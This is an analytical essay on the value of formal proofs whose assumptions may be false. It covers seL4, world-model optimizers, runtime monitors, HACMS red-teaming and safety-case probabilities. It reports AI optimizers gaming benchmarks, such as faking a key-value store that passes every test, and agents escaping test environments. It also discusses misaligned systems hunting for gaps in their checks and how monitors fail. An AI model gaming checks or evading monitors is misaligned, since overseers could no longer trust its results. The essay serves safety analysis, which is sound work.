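seL4's proof relied on a model of the processor that left timing out, but the processor at least had a manual. Once researchers knew what the manual omitted, they could write a stricter contract, test chips against it, and ask manufacturers for an instruction that resets the hidden state. None of this is possible for the society in which a general-purpose AI system gives advice and places orders. Nobody wrote a specification of it and no manufacturer can change it on request. It also reacts to the system, as when people learn which requests get past a filter.

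Engineers already tend to leave the most difficult assumptions unstated. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees in 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. About half of the labels they gave them concern the mathematical form of the model or how well it fits the machine. Only 8.5 percent concern sensors and perception, although a car can't avoid a pedestrian it fails to detect. Neural networks and human behavior each account for less than 6 percent. Papers about systems that contain a neural network usually treat it as some smooth function and don't state what it has to get right. The figure for human behavior is probably too low for the field as a whole, because Li and colleagues left out research on human-machine interaction.

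Other guarantees about AI, such as the guarantee that an agent reads only files in its workspace, need no model of society. This one assumes that Python, Linux and the hardware work correctly. Verified software makes the same assumptions, and they could fail here for the same reasons. Moon and Varshney compare their omission of hardware behavior to seL4's exclusion of hardware faults.

Physical systems that scientists understand well fall between these extremes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, recommends it for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. The post adds that a vague model can still support a proof as long as it allows everything that can happen (a "sound overapproximation").

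The post's boldest example is a proof that a virus can't infect people. The method would be to compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a human body. If no pair could, the virus would be harmless, at least as an infection. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells, and it wouldn't cover toxins. This is a real answer to Dickson's objection, but it needs a model of protein interactions that never misses a way in. The post acknowledges that the wider defense it would base on this method is beyond current abilities.

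### One wrong approval in a thousand

Whether anything runs into a false assumption depends on how plans get chosen. Suppose a world model wrongly approves 1 plan in 1,000. Someone who picks a plan at random will seldom have a problem. But suppose an optimizer, a program that searches for the plan with the best predicted result, compares 10,000 plans. The chance that at least one of them is a wrong approval is

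`1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995`

On average, ten plans will be wrongly approved. If these score better than the sound ones, the optimizer will almost always pick one of them, even though the model is no less accurate than before.

The calculation treats the plans as independent. If they came in 100 batches of near-copies, and the model were right or wrong about a whole batch at once, the chance of any error would be only 9.5 percent. The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays the same during the search. The rate may rise, because an optimizer can move toward unusual plans for which the model has little data.

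The most important assumption is that wrongly approved plans tend to score higher than sound ones. If a plan's score is unrelated to whether its approval is wrong, comparing more plans does no harm. But even a small advantage for wrongly approved plans is enough to cause harm, for example if sound plans score anywhere from 0 to 100, wrongly approved ones score anywhere from 0 to 110, and the model approves every plan.

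| Plans compared | Errors score like other plans | Errors can score up to 10 percent higher | Errors always score best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 60% | 99.995% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |

Each figure is the chance that the chosen plan was wrongly approved. A sound overapproximation would make every figure zero, because it never approves an unsafe plan. However, nobody can certify that a model of an open setting is a sound overapproximation.

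Real planners behave much like the middle columns. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that search a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the results of a series of actions. One standard planner tries 300 series of actions, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, generates 300 more like them, and does this for 30 rounds, trying 9,000 in all. In one task, the planner had to get through a door in a wall, and Tian and colleagues ran its current plan in a simulator after every round. The share of plans that worked fell from 56 percent after 11 rounds to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the model predicted better and better results. The model's predictions were almost useless for telling the failures from the successes.

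In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six it failed on at most 8 percent, so the model's errors don't always make bad plans score well. A simple repair raised success on the wall task from 39 to 76 percent. It adds a small second network that computes which actions would connect the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. These were small simulated tasks with no proofs involved, but ordinary search was enough to find the bad plans, without hidden aims or any information about the model's flaws.

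*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one way of acting scores better than another in the model but worse in reality. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible ways of acting is large. Restricting an agent to a short list isn't guaranteed to prevent it. However, the definition counts even slight reversals, including ones an optimizer may never reach. Using a looser definition that tolerates small losses, the paper derives a "safe horizon", a planning length within which exploitation can't occur.

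The same kind of selection happens when developers reward an AI system for answers that an automatic checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favors wrongly accepted answers over correct ones that earn the same reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a checker does damage when it rejects good answers, but does more damage, for the same amount of error, when it accepts bad ones.

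If a checker sometimes passes wrong answers, repeated attempts don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. Suppose 5 percent of a system's attempts are correct and pass, and another 1 percent are wrong but pass. The first attempt to pass has a five in six chance of being correct, however many attempts the system may make. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this limit in programming tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They concluded that the best number of attempts is often below ten when wrong answers are penalized.

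Krentsel and colleagues collect cases in which AI systems exploited such gaps. Developers asked an optimizer to speed up a key-value store, a database that should return whatever its users put in. The benchmark filled it with predictable values, so the optimizer's version stored only the number that generated them and recomputed each value on request. It was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it would have lost any real customer's data. In another case, an optimizer asked to balance work among the parts of an AI model improved its score by giving some parts no work. In 2026, AI agents also got out of test environments that their evaluators had assumed were closed.

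One wrong approval per 1,000 attempts would be a good rate for a code checker. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, in which 7.8 percent of the solutions counted as correct failed the original developers' own tests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 7.8 percent is a share of accepted solutions rather than of all attempts, but the audit shows how lenient even carefully screened tests can be.

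### Chance, attackers and the system itself

A false assumption can stay harmless for years until something tests it. A useful way to separate accidents, misuse and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) is by what tests the assumption.

| Type of failure | What tests the assumption | Case in software | Case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Chance | Ariane 5 | A car meets weather that its training data lacked |
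| Misuse | An outside attacker | Spectre, KRACK | Someone manipulates a world model's predictions |
| Misalignment | The system's own search | None close | A system looks for plans that its checker wrongly approves |

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about forty seconds into its first flight in 1996. De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, traces one cause to guidance software from the older Ariane 4, which stored horizontal velocity as a 16-bit number that could not exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 was faster, so the number overflowed, both in the main unit and in the backup, which ran the same program. Nothing in the code recorded the assumption about speed, so the people who reused it had no easy way to see that the assumption was now false. Nobody had formally verified this software, but a proof written for Ariane 4 could have rested on the same assumption.

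The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, failed in a similar way. Earlier models had hardware that shut the machine down when something went wrong, so faults in the software went unnoticed. The manufacturer removed that hardware but kept the software because it seemed reliable, and the new machine killed or seriously injured several patients.

Attackers look for a case in which an assumption fails and then cause it on purpose. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes how an attacker who can alter a world model's predictions could make harmful behavior look like the best option. This would mislead both a planner that uses the model and an evaluator who uses it to judge whether another system is safe.

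In misalignment, the system covered by the guarantee is itself searching for gaps in it. The closest parallel in verified software is an optimizing compiler that stops a program from erasing a cryptographic key because its specification permits that. But a compiler applies fixed rules, whereas a capable AI system could keep looking for new gaps. The system need not be hostile to do this, since the planners in the wall task were only trying to reach a goal. A system with unintended aims would be worse, because it could prefer the errors that people are least likely to notice.

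As long as its assumptions hold, a worst-case guarantee protects equally well against chance, attackers and the system itself. The differences between them affect how soon a false assumption does damage. For accidents and misuse, the record of verified software is therefore a fair guide to what would happen with AI. For misalignment, it is probably too reassuring, because a misaligned AI could search for gaps in its own proof, which no kernel has ever done.

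### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Software can check assumptions while a system runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, which derives a run-time monitor from a verified model and proves the monitor correct. The monitor sits between the controller and the parts that move the machine. If the controller's decision doesn't fit the model, the monitor blocks it and a safe fallback takes over.

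*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a simple example of such a check. Let p be a position that must stay above 0, such as a car's distance from a wall. Let v be the velocity that the controller has just chosen, negative if the car is approaching the wall, and T the time until its next decision. The monitor requires

`p + T × v > 0`

At 10 meters from the wall, with one decision per second, the monitor accepts a velocity of −8 meters per second, which leaves 2 meters, and blocks −12, which would cause a collision. The controller can be an unverified neural network because the monitor checks only the network's decisions. The safety proof therefore does not depend on the network being correct.

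The check still assumes that the car moves as the model predicts, so *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses monitors that test the model itself. If the car should be 2 meters from the wall and the sensors show 1, something about the brakes, the road or the sensors doesn't match the model, but by then the car has already moved too far. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to imperfect sensors and detects violations at the earliest possible moment. However, its result about recovery still holds in the model, and depends on the fallback acting as soon as the violation starts.

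A lot then depends on the fallback. The ground robots in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) can stop, but an aircraft or an AI system that runs a power grid can't. For such cases, the defense of Dalrymple's proposal suggests a design in which an advanced controller stays in charge only while a simpler, trusted one could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier has to check only two steps ahead, which is much easier than proving the advanced controller safe forever, but it still needs a correct model of which states the simpler controller can recover from.

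When a guarantee depends on assumptions, it is natural to check them while the system runs. A critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. This is right about an unconditional guarantee, which nobody can have.

Monitors can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists incomplete coverage, old data, wrong thresholds, interruptions, and so many alerts that people stop responding. It recommends that designers specify, for each assumption, the signal to watch, the value that counts as a violation, the required response and its deadline, and who is responsible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes letting the trusted controller take over as soon as the assumptions are no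 longer supported, for example because the inputs no longer resemble the training data, even if nothing unsafe has happened yet.

People can monitor only the assumptions they have thought of. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a monitor for every important observable assumption, but warn that monitors derived from the same documents as the program can have the same omissions. For example, a monitor based on seL4's model would have missed Spectre. For a general-purpose AI system, there may also be no signal for checking whether the important assumptions hold. No sensor shows whether an AI adviser's answer has misled someone, whereas a car's distance from a wall is easy to measure.

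### Time to repair

Researchers disclosed Spectre before any known attack had used it, so manufacturers and software developers could start on defenses early. A bug in Lean's kernel took an hour to fix, while Rowhammer still has no complete defense after more than a decade. Even the slow repairs have been tolerable, partly because attacking a computer takes skill and people can usually restore what an attack damages.

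An AI system may be the first to find a false assumption, while people are using it. The key-value store was easy to fix because its developers could add the missing requirement, change the benchmark and run the search again. Those steps wouldn't undo the harm if an agent had sent an irreversible payment or ordered a dangerous DNA sequence. Automatic deployment makes this worse, since one wrong approval can affect many users before anybody looks at the results.

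Böhme proposes treating a finished proof as the start of a cycle. People attack the verified system, work out which assumption, property or tool made the attack possible, correct it, fix the system and redo the proof. The cycle ends when nobody can find another attack, but this is good evidence of security only if people have tried hard to find one. Böhme therefore recommends bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report.

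AI can do much of this searching. It found hundreds of bugs in Anthropic's 123 libraries and several in Lean. The defense of Dalrymple's proposal recommends using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a specification, so that people notice what they forgot to rule out. Krentsel and colleagues expect more capable agents to close the common and well-documented gaps. They expect the remaining gaps to involve rare conditions or knowledge that only one organization has, and each to take more effort to find than the last.

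Developers can also use the optimizer to look for errors in their own world model before release. Tian and colleagues' test runs each of the optimizer's plans in a simulator and counts the failures, and about 50 problems are enough for a first result. This works because a failed plan in a simulator hurts nobody and the simulator determines what happens. For a plan that might release a pathogen, the only simulator is another world model, which may share the first one's errors.

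The search before release would also have to be about as thorough as the one afterward. If a model wrongly approves 1 plan in 10,000, a test of 10,000 random plans has about a 37 percent chance of finding no errors. A system that later compares ten million plans will encounter about a thousand that the model wrongly approves.

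## What is a guarantee worth if its assumptions may be false?

A guarantee can be worth something even when one of its assumptions is false, because people fix bugs while proving it and learn which parts of the system they still have to check. Murray and van Oorschot describe the benefits and drawbacks of a proof for the people who use the software. The US military tested the benefit by letting professional hackers attack aircraft running partly verified software.

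### What a proof delivers

The most familiar benefit of verification is a qualified guarantee, which holds wherever the model matches the real system. Even experts need time to work out what such a guarantee covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that it took about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two graduate lectures on it.

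A proof also lets an evaluator skip the verified code and concentrate on the proof's assumptions. Gerwin Klein of the seL4 team explained in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so both attackers and auditors have to look at what remains.

People also find defects while they work on a proof. The Needham-Schroeder protocol, published in the 1970s, lets two computers confirm each other's identity. In the 1990s Gavin Lowe used formal methods to find an attack on it that researchers had missed. Jonathan Shapiro, who designed secure operating systems, argued that proof makes code more robust mostly because it forces people to understand the problem rigorously, and much less because they finish the proof. If he is right, an unfinished proof is still useful, though it guarantees nothing.

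seL4 itself provides an example. The 2013 paper on its confidentiality proof warned about processor registers that the kernel never reads and forgets to clear. Within a month, Anna Lyons discovered that seL4 already had a leak of this kind, on the very platform for which the team had verified it. Arm processors keep a small record of whether a program has reserved a memory location for an update. The kernel didn't clear this record when it switched programs, so one program could have used it to signal to another. The proof had missed the leak because the model didn't include the record. The team then used a more detailed model of Arm's instructions to prove a confidentiality property, mainly as a way to search for other state that the kernel should clear.

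### What it costs

Developers usually have to change software to prove something about it. Some of these changes also stop attacks, but others only make the proof easier, and a few could introduce weaknesses that the proof can't detect. For example, the seL4 team added a scheduler for the confidentiality proof, which may have created timing channels. Murray and van Oorschot know of no measurements of how much the changes that help proofs overlap with those that stop attacks.

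WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, shows how hard it can be to judge what a guarantee is worth. To analyze its two phases separately with standard methods, Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to the protocol and proved the altered version secure. The proof therefore applies only if users accept an extra message before communication can start. It doesn't show whether that message stops a real attack or is needed only for the proof.

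Proofs can also limit how people use the software. seL4's confidentiality theorem requires device interrupts to be off. Some systems only need to keep memory separate and could reasonably leave interrupts on, but the theorem doesn't cover them. It may be possible to prove a version that covers these systems, though nobody had done so by 2018.

Proofs are also brittle. A small change to the code can invalidate much of a proof, as De Millo and colleagues feared, and if one assumption is false, it is hard to tell how much of the guarantee is left. Murray and van Oorschot expect a large proof to keep some value when one of its many assumptions fails, since it would be naive to expect all of them to hold in practice. But they leave open whether anyone can measure that value.

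Users face these drawbacks whether or not the assumptions hold, and many never read the assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot suspect that the people most likely to call a proof an unconditional guarantee are the least likely to ask whether its assumptions are true. Few people outside certification laboratories have a reason to check. A company may buy a verified product to limit its legal liability, whether or not anyone there believes the guarantee.

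### Hackers against a helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team, experts whose job is to attack a system, first attacked the original versions and broke into the helicopter within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues.

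In the new design, the computer that communicates with the ground runs seL4, which keeps the computer's programs apart. The researchers wrote many of the critical programs in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. They put the camera software in a separate Linux system, which they expected attackers to be able to break.

According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the rules gave the red team some large advantages: six weeks for each test and all the source code and design documents. But the team could not touch the aircraft or attack the hardware, which presumably excluded Rowhammer. The designers also did not promise that the system would withstand radio jamming or an attacker who had taken over an authorized user's identity.

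In the first phase, the red team failed to break into the quadcopter by radio. In the second, it started with full control of the camera's Linux system, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. It could destroy the camera software but could not get out of the Linux partition or disturb the flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a similar test on the helicopter in February 2017, in flight with a safety pilot on board. Malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick disabled some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

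The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more cautious than most later accounts. It credits the builders with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but also describes remaining vulnerabilities. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. Attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modeled its deceleration poorly. The radio links had weaknesses, many of which the program had decided not to address. The report also warns that non-experts may think the tools guarantee more than they do, and build insecure systems as a result.

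As in the searches of verified compilers and libraries, the problems were in specifications, in parts that nobody had tried to secure, and in how people understood the guarantees. The red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaks in isolation in the verified components, according to its conclusions as quoted by Cofer and colleagues.

DARPA's official case study, *HACMS*, says the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay inside the camera's partition. But running Linux in that partition required a version of seL4 that supports virtual machines, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists only functional correctness as proved for that version on Arm. The article also acknowledges that the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal.

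The tests don't show how much the proofs contributed either. The rebuilt quadcopter's software checked that commands came from an authorized sender, was written in a language that prevents memory errors, and isolated the camera from everything else. The original did none of this, and a careful team could have made all three changes without proving anything. A fair comparison would be between the verified aircraft and one of the same design that engineers had tested but not verified.

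In August 2021 DARPA invited anyone at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, to attack the quadcopter. A DARPA program manager says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* that nobody succeeded. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, wrote that its verified security had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". Neither account reports how many people tried, or for how long. The organizers had also disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, and someone who had found a new way into seL4 could have sold it or kept it secret. The challenge is therefore much weaker evidence than six weeks of work by professionals who had the source code.

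### The risk in numbers

Let A mean that all the assumptions hold, including the assumption that the specification rules out the harm in question. The probability of harm is then

`P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)`

where the vertical bar means "given that". A valid proof makes the first term zero. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that some assumption is false, and that a false assumption leads to harm 2 percent of the time. The risk is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If an adversary finds and uses every false assumption, the 2 percent becomes 100 percent and the risk is 0.05, which is 50 times as high.

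We can see what the proof is worth by comparing the verified system with an unverified version. Suppose that when all the assumptions hold, bugs in the unverified version would cause accidental harm 1 percent of the time, and an adversary would find a usable bug half the time.

| What leads to harm | Risk without a proof | Risk with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.0105 | 0.001 |
| An adversary | 0.525 | 0.05 |

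With these numbers, the proof cuts the risk to about a tenth of its original level in both cases. Against an adversary, it prevents far more harm, but far more harm also remains possible. A 1 in 20 risk may be very good for a web server, but it would be unacceptable for a machine that could release a pathogen.

The table uses the same second term with and without a proof, which probably understates the proof's value. Even when one assumption fails, the proof has usually removed bugs unrelated to that assumption, so P(harm | not A) should be lower with a proof than without one. This difference is the surviving value that Murray and van Oorschot would like to measure.

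seL4's developers know that one assumption behind its confidentiality theorem is false, so P(A), the probability that all the assumptions hold, is 0. Any value the proof has must therefore come from the attacks it rules out despite the false assumption. Attackers can still use timing attacks, but not the simpler routes that the theorem excludes.

An estimate of 5 percent for P(not A) could come from a list of assumptions. If a proof has 50 assumptions, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, whether or not they are independent. But the list contains only the assumptions that somebody has noticed, and people seldom record how often each kind fails. The bug searches in verified software can't provide these failure rates, because researchers chose which programs to examine.

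The chance that a false assumption leads to harm is even harder to estimate. Red-team tests provide some evidence, but there are too few of them. If six independent tests all fail to break a system, the chance that such a test succeeds could still be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence, because six tests that each had a 39 percent chance of success would all fail about 5 percent of the time. Later attackers may also be better than the testers. Murray and van Oorschot therefore think that quantifying security without a lot of data is "necessarily fraught".

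### A channel that may be perfect

Safety engineers have had to produce such numbers anyway, because regulators ask for them. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how modest trust in a simple component can support a much stronger claim about a whole system. The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software, and regulators required it to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The other is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

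Multiplying the failure rates of two such channels usually gives the wrong rate for both failing together. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on no others. Each channel then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 1 in 1,000,000. But both fail on 1 in 100 hard demands, which is 1 in 10,000 of all demands, a hundred times as often. Experiments have confirmed that engineers can't assume that separately developed programs fail independently.

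Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple channel is perfect, meaning that it will never fail, however long people use it. Let p be the probability that the ordinary channel fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. Then

`P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ p × q`

The system can fail only if the ordinary channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. The proof uses the cautious assumption that an imperfect channel fails whenever the ordinary one does. Multiplying the two probabilities is now correct because perfection is a property of the whole channel, so a demand that makes the ordinary channel more likely to fail can't change whether the simple one is perfect.

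A channel with a proof may still be imperfect, since its specification may be wrong. The estimate of q therefore has to allow for every way the proof's assumptions could be false.

The formula requires known values of p and q, but in practice people have to estimate them, and one discovery can change both estimates. If the ordinary channel fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, the designers of the simple channel may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always makes the system fail:

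`P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q`

In their example, C is 0.00001, p is 0.001 and q is 0.01. The product p × q is also 0.00001, so the total is about 0.00002, or 1 failure in 50,000 demands. If better proofs made the simple channel a hundred times less likely to be imperfect, the total would fall only to about 0.00001, because C would stay the same.

The three numbers come from different sources. Random testing can support values of p down to about 0.0001. Littlewood and Rushby base C on British nuclear regulation, which recommends against claiming a probability below 0.00001 for common faults. The value of q is a judgment based on testing, analysis and proof. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 0.01 to 0.0001 credible but admit that nobody has experience in assessing perfection.

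In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft relied on whichever one seemed healthier. The one in use had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn the crew when fuel was low, but the aircraft discarded its warnings unless both computers had failed. A single fault therefore disabled both the fuel system and its backup, because both depended on the same mistaken assessment that the computer was healthy. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

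### Guards for AI systems

The same formula could apply to an AI system with a simple verified guard that can stop it. Stopping must be safe, as it is for most software agents but not for an aircraft in flight. The guard's job must also be simple enough that the guard could plausibly be perfect. Blocking every payment above a limit could be simple enough, and perhaps Moon and Varshney's framework, which restricts an agent's files and tools, could be too. Recognizing misleading advice could not, because the guard would probably have to be another AI system, and the same cases might be hard for it.

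The common term C would also need attention, because it grows if the guard relies on the same sensors or world model as the AI system, or if one AI system wrote both the guard and its specification.

The value of p comes from random demands, which is reasonable for a reactor because its overheating isn't deliberate. But an attacker, or an AI system with unintended aims, could deliberately bring about the situations in which the AI system behaves badly. In the worst case p is 1, and the limit becomes C + (1 − C) × q, or about 0.01 with the numbers above, which is 500 times as high as before. Testing the AI system then doesn't lower the limit, and safety depends on the guard alone.

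The same 0.01 also limits the risk over an AI system's whole lifetime. The system never fails if the guard is perfect and there is no common fault, so the chance of any failure is at most about 0.01, however often the system acts. This is more encouraging than the risk of 0.00002 per demand, which would mean 20 expected failures in a million actions if each action carried a separate risk. No realistic amount of testing could show that the lifetime risk is this low for a system that makes millions of decisions a day.

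Guards can also stop a system unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby count these false alarms as a separate risk, because a second channel that can shut down a plant can also shut it down by mistake. With AI, users may also switch off a guard that keeps blocking harmless actions.

### Proofs, tests and safety cases

A statistical estimate from testing also depends on assumptions. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 consecutive random demands without a failure. They must draw these demands with the same probabilities as in real use and have a reliable way to tell whether each response was right. The method is impractical for much lower failure rates. Regulators want some kinds of aircraft failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and testing that claim the same way with a single aircraft would take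 more than 300,000 years.

Murray and van Oorschot point out that fuzzing also gives a qualified guarantee. It shows that a program is free of certain errors as long as the program, when in use, reaches only states that it reached during fuzzing. This assumption is almost certainly false for any large program, but few people are misled because few describe fuzzing as a guarantee.

| Evidence | What it covers | What it can miss |
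|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every input in the model, including an attacker's | Anything the model leaves out |
| Random testing | The real system, including parts that nobody modeled | Rare events, attackers, and changes in how people use the system |
| Red-team test | The real system under skilled attack | Attacks that the rules exclude or the testers don't think of |

Each kind of evidence can make up for some weaknesses of the others. Testing the finished program can reveal a faulty compiler or a mistake in the model, while a proof can rule out a failure on a rare input that 30,000 tests would probably miss. Red teams can look for assumptions that neither the tests nor the proof would check.

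Engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have since written several papers on AI assurance, recommend in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that every step in the argument be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true. This can require more evidence, but it confines any remaining doubt to the supporting claims, where people can look for it.

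The HACMS researchers used a tool called Resolute to build such arguments. One claim was that the aircraft carries out only unmodified commands from the ground station. Resolute divides this into two smaller claims, that the encryption is correct and that every command passes through the decryption component before anything acts on it. The tool checks the second claim by tracing the path of messages through a model of the system's design. It updates the argument whenever the design changes, which removes some of the brittleness that Murray and van Oorschot describe.

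According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the main claim of a safety case for AI should be that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". This makes the assumptions part of the claim. The approach works well for a system with one job, because engineers can describe the scope and check that the system stays inside it. But the scope of a general-purpose assistant includes almost anything its users might ask.

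A narrower claim is easier to support. Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent can't spend more than $1,000 a day without approval. The argument needs three claims: every payment goes through the guard, the guard adds up the day's payments correctly and blocks any that would exceed the limit, and nobody can give approval by impersonating a manager. A proof could support the second. The first needs a review of the whole system and a red team, and the third depends largely on how people behave.

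Because the argument is deductive, the probability that its conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each of the three claims is false. If an assessor puts these at 2 percent, 0.1 percent and 3 percent, the limit is 5.1 percent. A better proof about the guard could lower that limit by only 0.1 percentage points, so the company should spend any further money on the other two claims.
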